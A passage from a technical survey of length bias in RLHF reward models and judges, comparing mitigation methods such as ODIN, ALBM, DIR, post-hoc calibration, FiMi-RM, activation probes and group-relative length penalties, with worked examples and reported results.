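In a separate comparison, the team tested the length penalty alone, which replaces the reward $r$ with $r - \alpha L$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. They tried six values of $\alpha$ with ReMax and four with PPO. The penalty improved on the ordinary reward model's front, but by less than ODIN did. Because limited computing power allowed fewer penalty runs, the team compared only runs that shared their other settings.

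Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, a penalty proportional to length can remove only a linear relation, whereas ODIN's rank correlations disappeared as well. Second, the covariance between reward and length shifts as the policy changes, so a constant $\alpha$ that was right at the start may be wrong later. This second problem also applies to ODIN, because its quality head is fixed after training on OpenAssistant answers.

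Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with penalty-trained policies whose responses had about the same mean length, using 60 prompts per comparison. They preferred ODIN in every comparison, most clearly at a mean length of 260 tokens. In one published example, asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. A policy trained with PPO and a length penalty padded the same correction to 69 tokens with a reminder that this is basic maths and an offer of further help.

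### Picking the longer answer 73% of the time

The last two columns of the table above tell us how often each reward model scores the longer answer higher. When the chosen answer is longer, a correct verdict picks the longer one, and when the rejected answer is longer, an incorrect verdict does. For ODIN the arithmetic is

$$0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times (1 - 0.454) \approx 0.73$$

The same calculation gives 78% for the ordinary reward model. Chen and colleagues did not publish these two figures, but both follow from the accuracies they report. The correlation with length fell by more than 90%, while the rate of picking the longer answer fell by only five percentage points.

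Some of that 73% may be justified. The human raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, and a reward model's ranking tends to exaggerate a majority. If the longer answer had a 66% chance of being preferred in each pair, the most accurate ranking would pick it every time. The 45.4% is harder to justify, because it means that when the raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still ranked the longer one higher more than half the time.

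The near-zero correlation is compatible with this because it is pooled across prompts. New scores for the name and essay prompts show how:

| Prompt | Answer length | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 50 | 0.1 |
| Name | 100 | 1.0 |
| Essay | 500 | 0.0 |
| Essay | 550 | 0.9 |

The pooled correlation is exactly zero, yet the longer answer scores 0.9 higher on both prompts. If the answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 1$, a round of training would lengthen the mean answer by about 10.5 tokens on each prompt.

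ODIN's loss makes this kind of outcome possible. It computes one correlation over the chosen answers in a batch and another over the rejected ones, so neither compares the two answers in a pair. Training can therefore reduce both correlations by lowering both answers' scores equally on prompts that attract long answers, which changes neither the ranking loss nor which answer wins. Nobody has shown how much of ODIN's reduction came about this way, but the rate of picking the longer answer changed only a little, which suggests that much of it did.

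The policies' answer lengths are consistent with a remaining preference for length in the reward. Some ODIN policies in the head-to-head comparisons averaged 245 and 260 tokens, compared with Vicuna's 220. That growth could reflect better content, and the students liked the 260-token answers. Either way, a reward with almost no pooled correlation with length did not keep answers at their original length.

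### Restoring length where the prompt calls for it

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that methods like ODIN remove too much. A request to explain something to a five-year-old may deserve a long answer, whereas a narrow factual question may not. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and returns a weight $w(x)$. The reward is then

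$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

The ranking loss applies to this combined reward. ALBM also trains the quality head and the length head to each rank the pairs on its own, and keeps ODIN's correlation and orthogonality losses. Unlike ODIN, it also uses the length head during reinforcement learning.

Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with ODIN and with length-balanced data on WebGPT, again starting from Vicuna-7B. The last column shows how often each policy won and lost against the one trained on the ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4o. The remaining comparisons were ties.

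| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where the longer answer was chosen | Errors where the shorter answer was chosen | Policy length in tokens | Policy wins, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
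| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

The starting model wrote 198 tokens on average. Balancing cut that by more than a third and produced the least popular of the trained policies. Singhal and colleagues had no policy result for balancing on this dataset.

If the longer answer is chosen in about 56% of WebGPT pairs, as Singhal and colleagues found, the error rates imply that ODIN picks the longer answer about 48% of the time and the ordinary reward model 73% of the time. So ODIN removed the preference for longer answers on WebGPT but only reduced it on OpenAssistant, although its pooled correlation was near zero on both. A likely reason is that WebGPT consists of similar open questions, so differences between prompts contribute less to the pooled figure and the loss acts more directly on differences between rival answers. The WebGPT policy's answers also hardly grew,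 from 198 to 206 tokens.

Removing the preference for length lowered ODIN's accuracy by more than four points on WebGPT and by less than one point on OpenAssistant. As with balanced data, part of that loss is expected when the test labels favour longer responses.

ALBM has the smallest correlation in the table, yet by the same arithmetic it picks the longer answer about 59% of the time. This is intended, since the length head can raise the longer answer's score on some prompts. It is less clear whether it does so on the right prompts. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if its chosen answer was longer and "length-neutral" otherwise. These labels record whether the longer answer won, but a single pair can't show whether the question needed a long answer. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on the "length-sensitive" pairs.

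A test on forum posts from the SHP dataset gives better evidence. For each category of post, the team measured a reward model's sensitivity to length by comparing its accuracy when they lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one with its accuracy when they did the reverse. Across four categories, including baking and legal advice, ALBM's sensitivity followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than ODIN's.

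When GPT-4o judged the policies on prompts from "length-neutral" pairs, ODIN and ALBM both had win rates against the ordinary policy eight points higher than their loss rates. ALBM's whole advantage over ODIN came from "length-sensitive" prompts, where ALBM was 10 points ahead of the ordinary policy and ODIN was 14 points behind it. ALBM's answers were about 10% longer than ODIN's, and Bu and colleagues did not adjust the win rates for length. So the advantage could come from longer answers where readers want them, from GPT-4o's bias toward longer answers, or from both.

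ALBM's reward also risks making answers longer and longer over repeated rounds, because the weight $w(x)$ depends only on the prompt and doesn't change as answers grow. When the weight is positive, a longer answer gets a higher reward from the length head as long as that head's score rises with length. ALBM can learn that a prompt should get a longer answer, but its reward has no built-in point at which the answer is long enough.

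### Comparing the two answers in a pair

Correlation can also miss a curved relation between reward and length. If reward rises up to 300 tokens and falls beyond that, its Pearson correlation with length may be zero, yet it would still train a policy that gives short answers to write longer ones. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, replace correlation with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only when the two are independent.

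Their method, called DIR, has the objective

$$\max\; I(\text{verdict};\, x, y, \bar y) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{verdict};\, b)$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers and $b$ records whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. The first term rewards verdicts that depend on the content of the pair, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss serves as a stand-in for it. The second term penalises verdicts that depend on which answer is longer.

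Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so Li and colleagues minimise an estimated upper bound. They take the difference between the two answers' feature vectors, $\Delta h = h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)$, and train a small classifier $q$ to predict $b$ from it. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty on the reward model is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

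The first part measures how well the prediction for a pair fits that pair's own label, and the second measures how well it fits labels from the whole batch. If the features contain no information about which answer is longer, the two parts are equal on average and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the features so that they give it less information about which answer is longer.

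This addresses the weakness in ODIN's loss, because $b$ compares answers to the same prompt. If the verdict is independent of $b$, the reward model is equally accurate whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter. ODIN would fail that test, since its accuracies of 82.4% and 45.4% are far apart. On the OpenAssistant pairs, a reward model with 70% accuracy in both groups would pick the longer answer about 56% of the time.

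The measured effect on length was small, though. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468 with DIR. Li and colleagues report this as the lowest figure among the methods they tested, but it is still a strong correlation. Part of what remains may come from differences between prompts, which DIR's penalty doesn't address. The weight $\lambda$ also leaves some bias in place to preserve accuracy. Without a within-prompt correlation, it is impossible to tell which matters more.

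In Li and colleagues' training data, the chosen answers were on average about 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, yet the ordinary reward model still gave longer answers higher scores on the benchmark. They conclude that ordinary training can produce a preference for length even when the data don't show one. Alternatively, the benchmark's prompts with longer answers may have received higher scores overall.

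The policy results are more favourable. After PPO from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the policy trained with DIR wrote 679 tokens on average on a set of difficult prompts, compared with 722 for ALBM and 754 for the baseline. It beat the baseline in 54.3% of comparisons judged by a Qwen model. It averaged 66.2% on nine ability tests, against 63.9% for ALBM, 63.1% for the two-model method from *Loose lips sink ships* and 62.8% for the starting model. About three quarters of the gain over the starting model came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 33% to 56%. The comparison left out ODIN and tested a length penalty at only one fixed rate.

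DIR can target several biases at once by adding a classifier for each. When Li and colleagues penalised sycophancy as well as length, the correlation with length was 0.445, compared with 0.424 when they penalised length alone and 0.481 for the ordinary reward model. This small trade-off does not show whether removing one bias pushes a policy toward another.

### Labelling a second round

Chen and colleagues tested ODIN with one reward model, trained from one base model on one dataset, and kept it fixed throughout reinforcement learning. The policy trained for 702 steps, about three passes over the prompts. They did not use ODIN to label new answers and then train another reward model or policy on those labels. The *ODIN* preprint mentions the option of repeatedly collecting human preferences on the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model, but describes it as costly and dependent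 on good ratings.

Bu and colleagues tested their WebGPT-trained reward models on other data. ODIN's correlation with length rose from −0.07 on WebGPT to 0.10 on technical questions from Stack and 0.23 on assistant dialogues. The ordinary reward model's correlations were higher on both, at 0.36 and 0.66, so ODIN still helped. But ODIN's low correlation in training did not fully carry over to different kinds of answers, and a policy's answers also change from round to round.

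Marking the higher-scoring answer as chosen also makes a slight preference count as much as a strong one. If ODIN relabelled the OpenAssistant test pairs this way, the longer answer would be chosen in 73% of them, compared with 66% under the human labels. The next reward model would then train on data that favour length more than the original data did, even though ODIN's scores have almost no measured correlation with length. A new length head could absorb part of that preference, but its loss would again leave the comparison between rival answers largely unconstrained.

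## Subtracting length from the scores of finished reward models and judges

Balancing the data and adding a length head both require training a reward model. A developer who downloads a finished reward model, or pays for access to a judge model, can often change only its scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction for this situation that uses answers the reward model has already scored and requires no new labels or training.

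They assume that each score is the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + g(L)$$

Here $r^*$ is the score the model would give without length bias, and $g(L)$ is a bonus that depends only on the answer's length. The bonus can follow any curve that changes slowly with length, which makes it more flexible than a fixed bonus per token.

To estimate the bonus, Huang and colleagues look at the average score of all answers of about the same length, $\hat r(L)$. If answers of every length are equally good on average, these averages differ only because of the bonus. The corrected gap between two answers is then

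$$\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(L_1) - \hat r(L_2)\big]$$

Suppose a reward model has scored a short and a long answer to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Length | Score | Average score at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 300 | 2.4 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| B | 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 300 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The long answers score 1.0 higher on average, so the correction subtracts 1.0 from each long answer's score. On prompt A, the long answer led by 0.4 before the correction and trails by 0.6 after it. On prompt B, it led by 1.6 and still leads by 0.6.

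This treats the whole gap of 1.0 as bias. If 0.7 of the gap comes from the long answers being better, the right deduction is only 0.3, and the long answer should still win on prompt A by 0.1. Huang and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the average difference in true quality between any two lengths is zero.

Real collections rarely contain many answers of exactly the same length, so the averages need smoothing. Averaging over a fixed window around each length works, but the averages are noisy if the window is narrow and blur the curve if it is wide. Huang and colleagues prefer locally weighted regression. For each length, this method takes a fixed fraction of the answers, those closest in length, and fits a straight line to their scores, giving closer answers more weight. The line's value at that length is the smoothed average. The method then repeats the fit with less weight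 on answers whose scores lie far from the curve. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

### Results of the calibration

On RewardBench, calibration cut the mean absolute rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02 across 33 reward models. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character only reduced it to 0.21. Reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can be negligible for one and excessive for another. The average accuracy gain of 3.11 points reported in the abstract came from applying the penalty and then the calibration.

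Another test used language models that had answered the same questions three times: normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. The team measured how much a language model's win rate varied with these instructions. For eight strongly biased reward models, the variation was 9% to 12% after calibration and 12% to 38% after the fixed penalty.

Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores to label training data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B had each written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preference pair for DPO. Compared with training on the original scores, calibration raised the length-controlled win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama and 7 for Gemma. DPO also lowered the policies' average score on eight ability tests, in one case from 63.7% to 55.3%, and calibration reduced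 this loss.

### Fitting the curve during training

If a developer can retrain the reward model, an estimated length curve can also guide that training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* describes a method of this kind, FiMi-RM, which has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small network that receives only an answer's length to predict the reward model's score. Its loss rewards a high correlation between the prediction and the score.
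3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the curve keeps up as the bias changes.

In the published example, the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in places falls slightly. A constant penalty per token that suits short answers would therefore deduct too much from long ones. Huang and colleagues' calibration can also follow a curve, because it fits many short lines at different lengths, so the paper is misleading when it groups it with methods that assume a linear relation. The more important difference between the methods is that FiMi-RM changes the reward model itself.

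The team tested the correction on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of test pairs. For a Qwen2.5-7B reward model, the correction lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen answer was longer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the rejected answer was longer. These figures imply that the corrected model picked the longer answer about 57% of the time, down from 65%. ODIN, trained on the same data, picked the longer answer about 63% of the time.

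For the DPO test, each reward model relabelled 8,000 existing preference pairs. The Qwen policy trained on FiMi-RM's labels wrote responses averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 when trained on the ordinary reward model's labels and 244 on ODIN's. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 62.2%, compared with 58.6% for the ordinary reward model and 58.9% for ODIN. The gain was smaller with Gemma-2-9B, where the rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. The comparison did not include post-hoc calibration.

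### Removing verbosity from the model's activations

Both of these methods make the same adjustment to two answers of the same length, even if one is dense and the other padded. *One Bias After Another* describes a correction to the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long vector $h$ that the final layer turns into a score. If verbosity corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, removing that direction from $h$ should stop verbosity from affecting the score.

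To find the direction, the team used school maths questions. A language model wrote a correct solution to each question, averaging 171 words, and then a more verbose version, averaging 477. The difference between the average vectors for verbose and concise solutions, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$, which the team calls a probe. The correction replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

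If the final layer multiplies $h$ by a weight vector $w$, the score changes by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. For instance, suppose $w^\top p$ is 0.5, and $p^\top h$ is 3 for a verbose answer and 1 for a concise one. The correction lowers the verbose answer's score by 1.5 and the concise one's by 0.5, which removes an advantage of 1.0 for the verbose answer. If $w^\top p$ is negative, the correction removes a penalty on verbosity.

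The team checked how often five reward models scored a correct solution above an incorrect one, using first a concise and then a verbose version of the correct solution. An older model built on DeBERTa did better with the verbose version. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to prevent length bias, did worse with it, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The probe narrowed the gap in accuracy between the concise and verbose versions for both the older and newer models. Mean accuracy on RewardBench2, a newer version of RewardBench, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

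On RewardBench2 answers, the probe reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa, but raised it slightly for the four newer models, for example from 0.37 to 0.44. The team sees the rise as the removal of an overcorrection. But these four correlations were already positive before the probe was applied, so the models did not seem to penalise length on this benchmark as a whole. They may penalise it only on some kinds of prompt, such as maths questions, or the pooled correlation may not reflect the correlations within individual prompts.

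### Choosing among 64 answers to one prompt

Lamparth and colleagues compared calibration and the probe on those five reward models, using answers to the same prompt. This is not an independent test of the probe, because the results also appear in *One Bias After Another* and the two papers share three authors.

A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and the team selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. They fitted both corrections on answers to a separate set of prompts, building a new direction for the probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt in that set.

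Calibration worked very well by pooled correlation, cutting the mean absolute value from 0.316 to 0.037. The table shows the within-prompt correlations, which matter for choosing among 64 answers, and the length-controlled win rate of each corrected model's choices against the original model's.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: original, calibrated, probe | Win rate: calibrated, probe |
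|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168, +0.048, +0.005 | 50.4%, 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061, −0.099, −0.011 | 48.7%, 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134, −0.065, +0.087 | 50.1%, 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065, −0.138, +0.032 | 48.2%, 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088, −0.228, +0.041 | 51.2%, 51.8% |

After calibration, four models preferred shorter answers to the same prompt, though three of these models had originally preferred longer ones. For three of the four, the correlation with length was also stronger than before. The probe brought all five correlations closer to zero and improved the choices of four models. For the Allen model, it nearly eliminated the correlation but made the choices worse, so a correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better choices. Most of the win rates are close to 50%, and Lamparth and colleagues caution that a length-controlled win rate can itself respond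 to changes in length.

On school maths questions, calibration erred in the other direction. All five within-prompt correlations ended up positive, and those of the four newer models were further from zero than before. The Allen model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Average accuracy across the five models fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with calibration and rose to 62.8% with the probe. Nearly all of the probe's gain came from DeBERTa.

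A linear version of the calibration shows why it can fail in both directions. Let $s_w$ be the change in score per extra token among answers to the same prompt, and $s_b$ the change per extra token between the averages of different prompts. If a fraction $w$ of the variance in length lies within prompts, a line fitted to all answers together has the slope

$$s = w\,s_w + (1-w)\,s_b$$

Subtracting that line leaves a within-prompt slope of

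$$s_w - s = (1-w)(s_w - s_b)$$

This is zero only if the two slopes are equal or the answers to every prompt have the same average length. In the name and essay example from the first section, the shorter answer scored 0.1 higher on each prompt, but essays scored much higher than names. The pooled line rises by about 0.0022 per token, or 0.11 for 50 extra tokens. Subtracting this line increases the shorter answer's lead from 0.1 to 0.21 and reduces the pooled correlation from 0.98 to zero.

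On AlpacaEval, prompts that drew longer answers probably also drew higher scores, so calibration deducted too much for length. On the maths questions, harder problems probably drew longer solutions and lower scores. A line relating score to length, fitted across all the problems, would then slope downward, and subtracting it would raise the scores of longer solutions relative to shorter ones.

Huang and colleagues found that calibration reverses few verdicts in reward models with little length bias, but they measured that bias as the correlation between length and score across a whole benchmark. A newer model can have only a weak preference for longer responses to the same prompt, yet show a much stronger correlation across the benchmark. Calibration then makes a large correction for a small bias, which may be why it helped the strongly biased reward models of 2024 more than the newer ones.

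Huang and colleagues also let the developer choose the correction's strength, and a value near 1.4 worked best on RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues used the standard value of 1 throughout. A lower value might have suited the Skywork models on AlpacaEval, but not the Allen model, because the correction strengthened its existing preference for shorter answers. A better remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting, so that the line reflects only differences between answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of centring, but they tested the original calibration.

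### Correcting a judge model's verdicts

A judge model compares two answers, so its correction has to use the difference in their lengths. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and a regression then separates the influences on its verdicts. In outline, the model is

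$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \text{model} + \text{instruction} + f(\Delta L)$$

where $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers. After fitting, setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

The regression corrects a model's average result on a leaderboard. It is less useful for labelling training data because, as Huang and colleagues point out, it requires knowing which model wrote each answer and which instruction it answered. They instead applied their own calibration to GPT-4's individual verdicts. If the judge gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, its log-odds are 1.39. If answers with the same length advantage average log-odds of 1.0, subtracting that average leaves 0.39, or a 60% chance. The resulting rankings of language models agreed with human votes about as well as the length-controlled ones did. But the calibration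 requires probabilities, and many judges return only the winner.

An adjustment based only on length can't show why the longer answer won. *One Bias After Another* cites a 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues that splits the preference for an answer into the answer's desirability and its information density. Two pairs of answers can have the same gap in length but very different gaps in information, and a judge should treat those pairs differently.

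*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judges on two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after roughly 40% of it. For the padded pairs, the score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so zero means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the padded answer.

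| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's score means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the padded one, and GPT-4o's score means a difference of two. Llama and Gemini Pro showed much clearer preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of wordiness. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

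A length deduction that suits Llama would be wrong for Claude, which already scores shorter answers slightly higher. This may not be a bias, since a reader could reasonably prefer an answer without filler.

Fitting a separate correction for each judge solves only part of the problem. On the truncated pairs, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. It was about 2.5 times as long as the truncated one, close to the ratio in the padded pairs, so a correction based only on length would lower the scores of complete and padded answers by similar amounts. It gets both kinds of pair right only if the judge's preference for completeness is clearly stronger than its preference for padding.

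None of the prompting strategies Soumik tried consistently reduced the preference for longer answers across the judges. The strategies included detailed rubrics, step-by-step reasoning, and judging each pair in both orders. Combining these three did raise Claude's agreement with human labels from 58.0% to 69.5%.

### Refitting the correction in every round

None of these tests used a corrected feedback model to label a second round of answers from the policy it had trained. The covariance rule gives a rough estimate of what would happen. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and their rewards have a standard deviation of half of $\beta$. The original Skywork Qwen 0.6B model (within-prompt correlation +0.088) would lengthen the policy's average answer by about 4 tokens in a round, and the calibrated model (−0.228) would shorten it by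 about 11. Calibration would reverse the drift and speed it up, even though the pooled correlation would suggest that it had removed the bias.

A correction kept from the first round can go out of date, like a reward model frozen after balancing. For example, the fitted curve has no data for answers longer than any in the original collection. Calibration takes little enough compute to repeat on each new batch, but refitting the pooled curve doesn't remove the error from mixing prompts. If training narrows the range of lengths within each prompt, as in the ten-round example, $w$ falls and $(1-w)(s_w - s_b)$ grows even if the two slopes stay the same.

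Centring each prompt before refitting would work better. In the linear version, the covariances between length and corrected score would then sum to zero across prompts. By the covariance rule, the policy's overall average length would stay roughly constant from round to round, as long as rewards were small compared with $\beta$. Answers to some prompts could still get longer while answers to others got shorter. As with balanced labels, this would not undo lengthening from earlier rounds.

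## Length penalties in the reinforcement learning reward

A developer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning can leave the feedback model's scores as they are and charge the policy for length during training. The simplest charge is an additive penalty, the method that Chen and colleagues compared with ODIN:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha L$$

Here $\alpha$ is the charge per token. (DPO has no separate reward, so a length term has to go into its loss.)

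The effect of a given $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a 300-token answer scores 12 and a 200-token answer to the same prompt scores 10. The longer answer leads by 2 points and has 100 more tokens, so the ranking reverses once the penalty exceeds 2 points per 100 tokens. At 1 point per 100 tokens, the longer answer still wins by 9 to 8, but at 3 points the shorter one wins by 4 to 3.

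Suppose another reward model ranks answers identically but gives scores a tenth as large, 1.2 and 1.0. Its break-even penalty is 0.2 points per 100 tokens. The penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens that preserved the first model's ranking now gives −1.8 and −1.0, so the shorter answer wins.

Singhal and colleagues allowed for this in 2023 by tying the penalty to the spread of the rewards:

$$r' = r + \Big(1 - \frac{L}{N}\Big)\sigma$$

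Here $N$ is a maximum length and $\sigma$ is a moving average of the rewards' standard deviation, so each token lowers the reward by $\sigma/N$. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not improve during training. Variants such as a penalty beyond a length threshold failed in similar ways. Training worked on RLCD, where the penalty reduced the policy's average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but simulated judges preferred these answers to the unpenalised policy's only 44% of the time.

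### Why a fixed coefficient goes stale

In the model $r = q + bL$, the ideal penalty per unit of length is $\alpha = b$. A developer can't observe $b$ directly but can measure the slope of reward against length among answers to the same prompt, $\mathrm{Cov}(L,r)/\mathrm{Var}(L)$. Setting $\alpha$ to that slope makes the covariance between length and the penalized reward zero, which removes the first-order pressure on length.

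The slope describes the answers the policy was writing when the developer measured it. If the length bonus flattens for longer answers, like the curve in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the penalty becomes too high as the policy's answers grow. The penalty can also become too low if the policy starts writing a kind of long answer that the reward model scores especially highly. The part of the slope that reflects quality changes too, because extra tokens add less once an answer covers the essentials.

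GRPO adds another complication. It turns the rewards for a group of answers to one prompt into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As the policy improves, the answers in a group may become almost equally good. The quality differences shrink while the length penalty stays the same, so length accounts for more and more of the advantage.

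### Measuring length against the group

A penalty can adapt to the policy if it compares each answer's length with the others in its group. NVIDIA described such a method, group relative length control (GRLC), in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the reward then changes by

$$\lambda\,(w_i - \bar w), \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

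with $\lambda = 0.5$. The shortest answer therefore gains half a point on the longest. It receives another half point if its judge score reaches the group's 80th percentile. GRLC applies both adjustments separately to the final answer and to the reasoning the policy writes before it.

NVIDIA introduced GRLC because responses grew rapidly during training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the judge never saw, so a direct preference for long text can't explain it. The team compares the growth to models using more computation to earn better rewards. GRLC reduced verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy, and NVIDIA used the same adjustments in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

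Group-relative coefficients can still need changing during a run. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small conversational model, NVIDIA first raised the length penalties to stop verbosity from growing. It then tightened and loosened them in cycles while switching a filter for overlong responses on and off, which improved accuracy and kept verbosity down. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a penalty that is active only in certain phases of training a code-judging model. In a comparison run with the penalty always on, the median response fell from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, but the number of investigation turns also fell from 10 to 7, and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

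GRLC's formula also has a weakness when answers are similar in length, because the shortest answer gains the same half point whether it is 10 or 1,000 tokens shorter than the longest.

### Multiplying the reward by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proposed Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³). It multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

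$$\hat R_i = R_i\,S_i, \qquad S_i = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, L_i/\bar L}$$

where $\bar L$ is the group's mean length. GRPO then calculates advantages from $\hat R$.

Multiplying the reward by a length factor is most clearly better than adding a length penalty when every answer in a group is wrong and earns zero. An additive penalty still ranks short wrong answers above long ones. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a tiny penalty then produces advantages as large as a big penalty would, and the policy learns to give shorter wrong answers. GR³ multiplies, so every reward in such a group stays at zero and length has no effect.

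The general difference shows up in how far each reward lies from its group mean:

$$\text{additive:}\quad (R-\mu_R) + \lambda(S-\mu_S)$$

$$\text{multiplicative:}\quad \mu_S(R-\mu_R) + R(S-\mu_S) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,S)$$

The additive version gives the length term a fixed weight $\lambda$. The multiplicative version weights it by the answer's own reward, so shortness helps a good answer more than a bad one. In Li and colleagues' comparison, additive shaping quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every $\lambda$ they tried. Penalizing length only when the reward exceeded a threshold also did worse than plain GRPO in chat training.

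Multiplication removes the dependence on the reward's units. If the 300- and 200-token answers above form a group, their mean length is 250 and the ranking reverses when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.83. Dividing both scores by ten doesn't change this. Adding 100 to both does, lowering the break-even to about 0.05. This matters because Bradley-Terry training leaves such a constant undetermined. Negative scores are worse, since shrinking a negative number raises it and the factor then favours long answers. For chat, Li and colleagues therefore pass the scores through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1:

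$$R(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference answer.

Using the ratio $L_i/\bar L$ avoids two problems in earlier methods. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a method by Ayoub and colleagues that multiplies the reward by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer keeps 82% of its reward after 200 tokens but only 14% after 2,000, even if the problem needs that many. A method by Arora and Zanette, whose formula appears in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), measures an answer's length in standard deviations from the mean for its prompt. On an easy prompt, where the answers may vary by only a few tokens, a slightly longer answer then looks like an extreme outlier. Li and colleagues think this explains why two settings of that method scored only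 60.5% and 76.0% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO and 88.7% for GR³.

The last part of GR³, advantage-aware calibration, chooses $\alpha$. Imagine an answer with the highest reward in its group, $R_{\max}$, and average length. Its advantage should not become negative, which requires

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1+\alpha} \;\ge\; \mu_{\hat R}$$

where $\mu_{\hat R}$ is the group's mean reward after rescaling. In a short initial phase, the team tries several values and keeps the largest one that satisfies the condition in almost every group, for example 99.9%. It would be impossible to protect every top-scoring answer. If all answers in a group earn the maximum, the longest must fall below the mean however small $\alpha$ is, so the team leaves such groups out of training.

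### GR³ with a learned reward model

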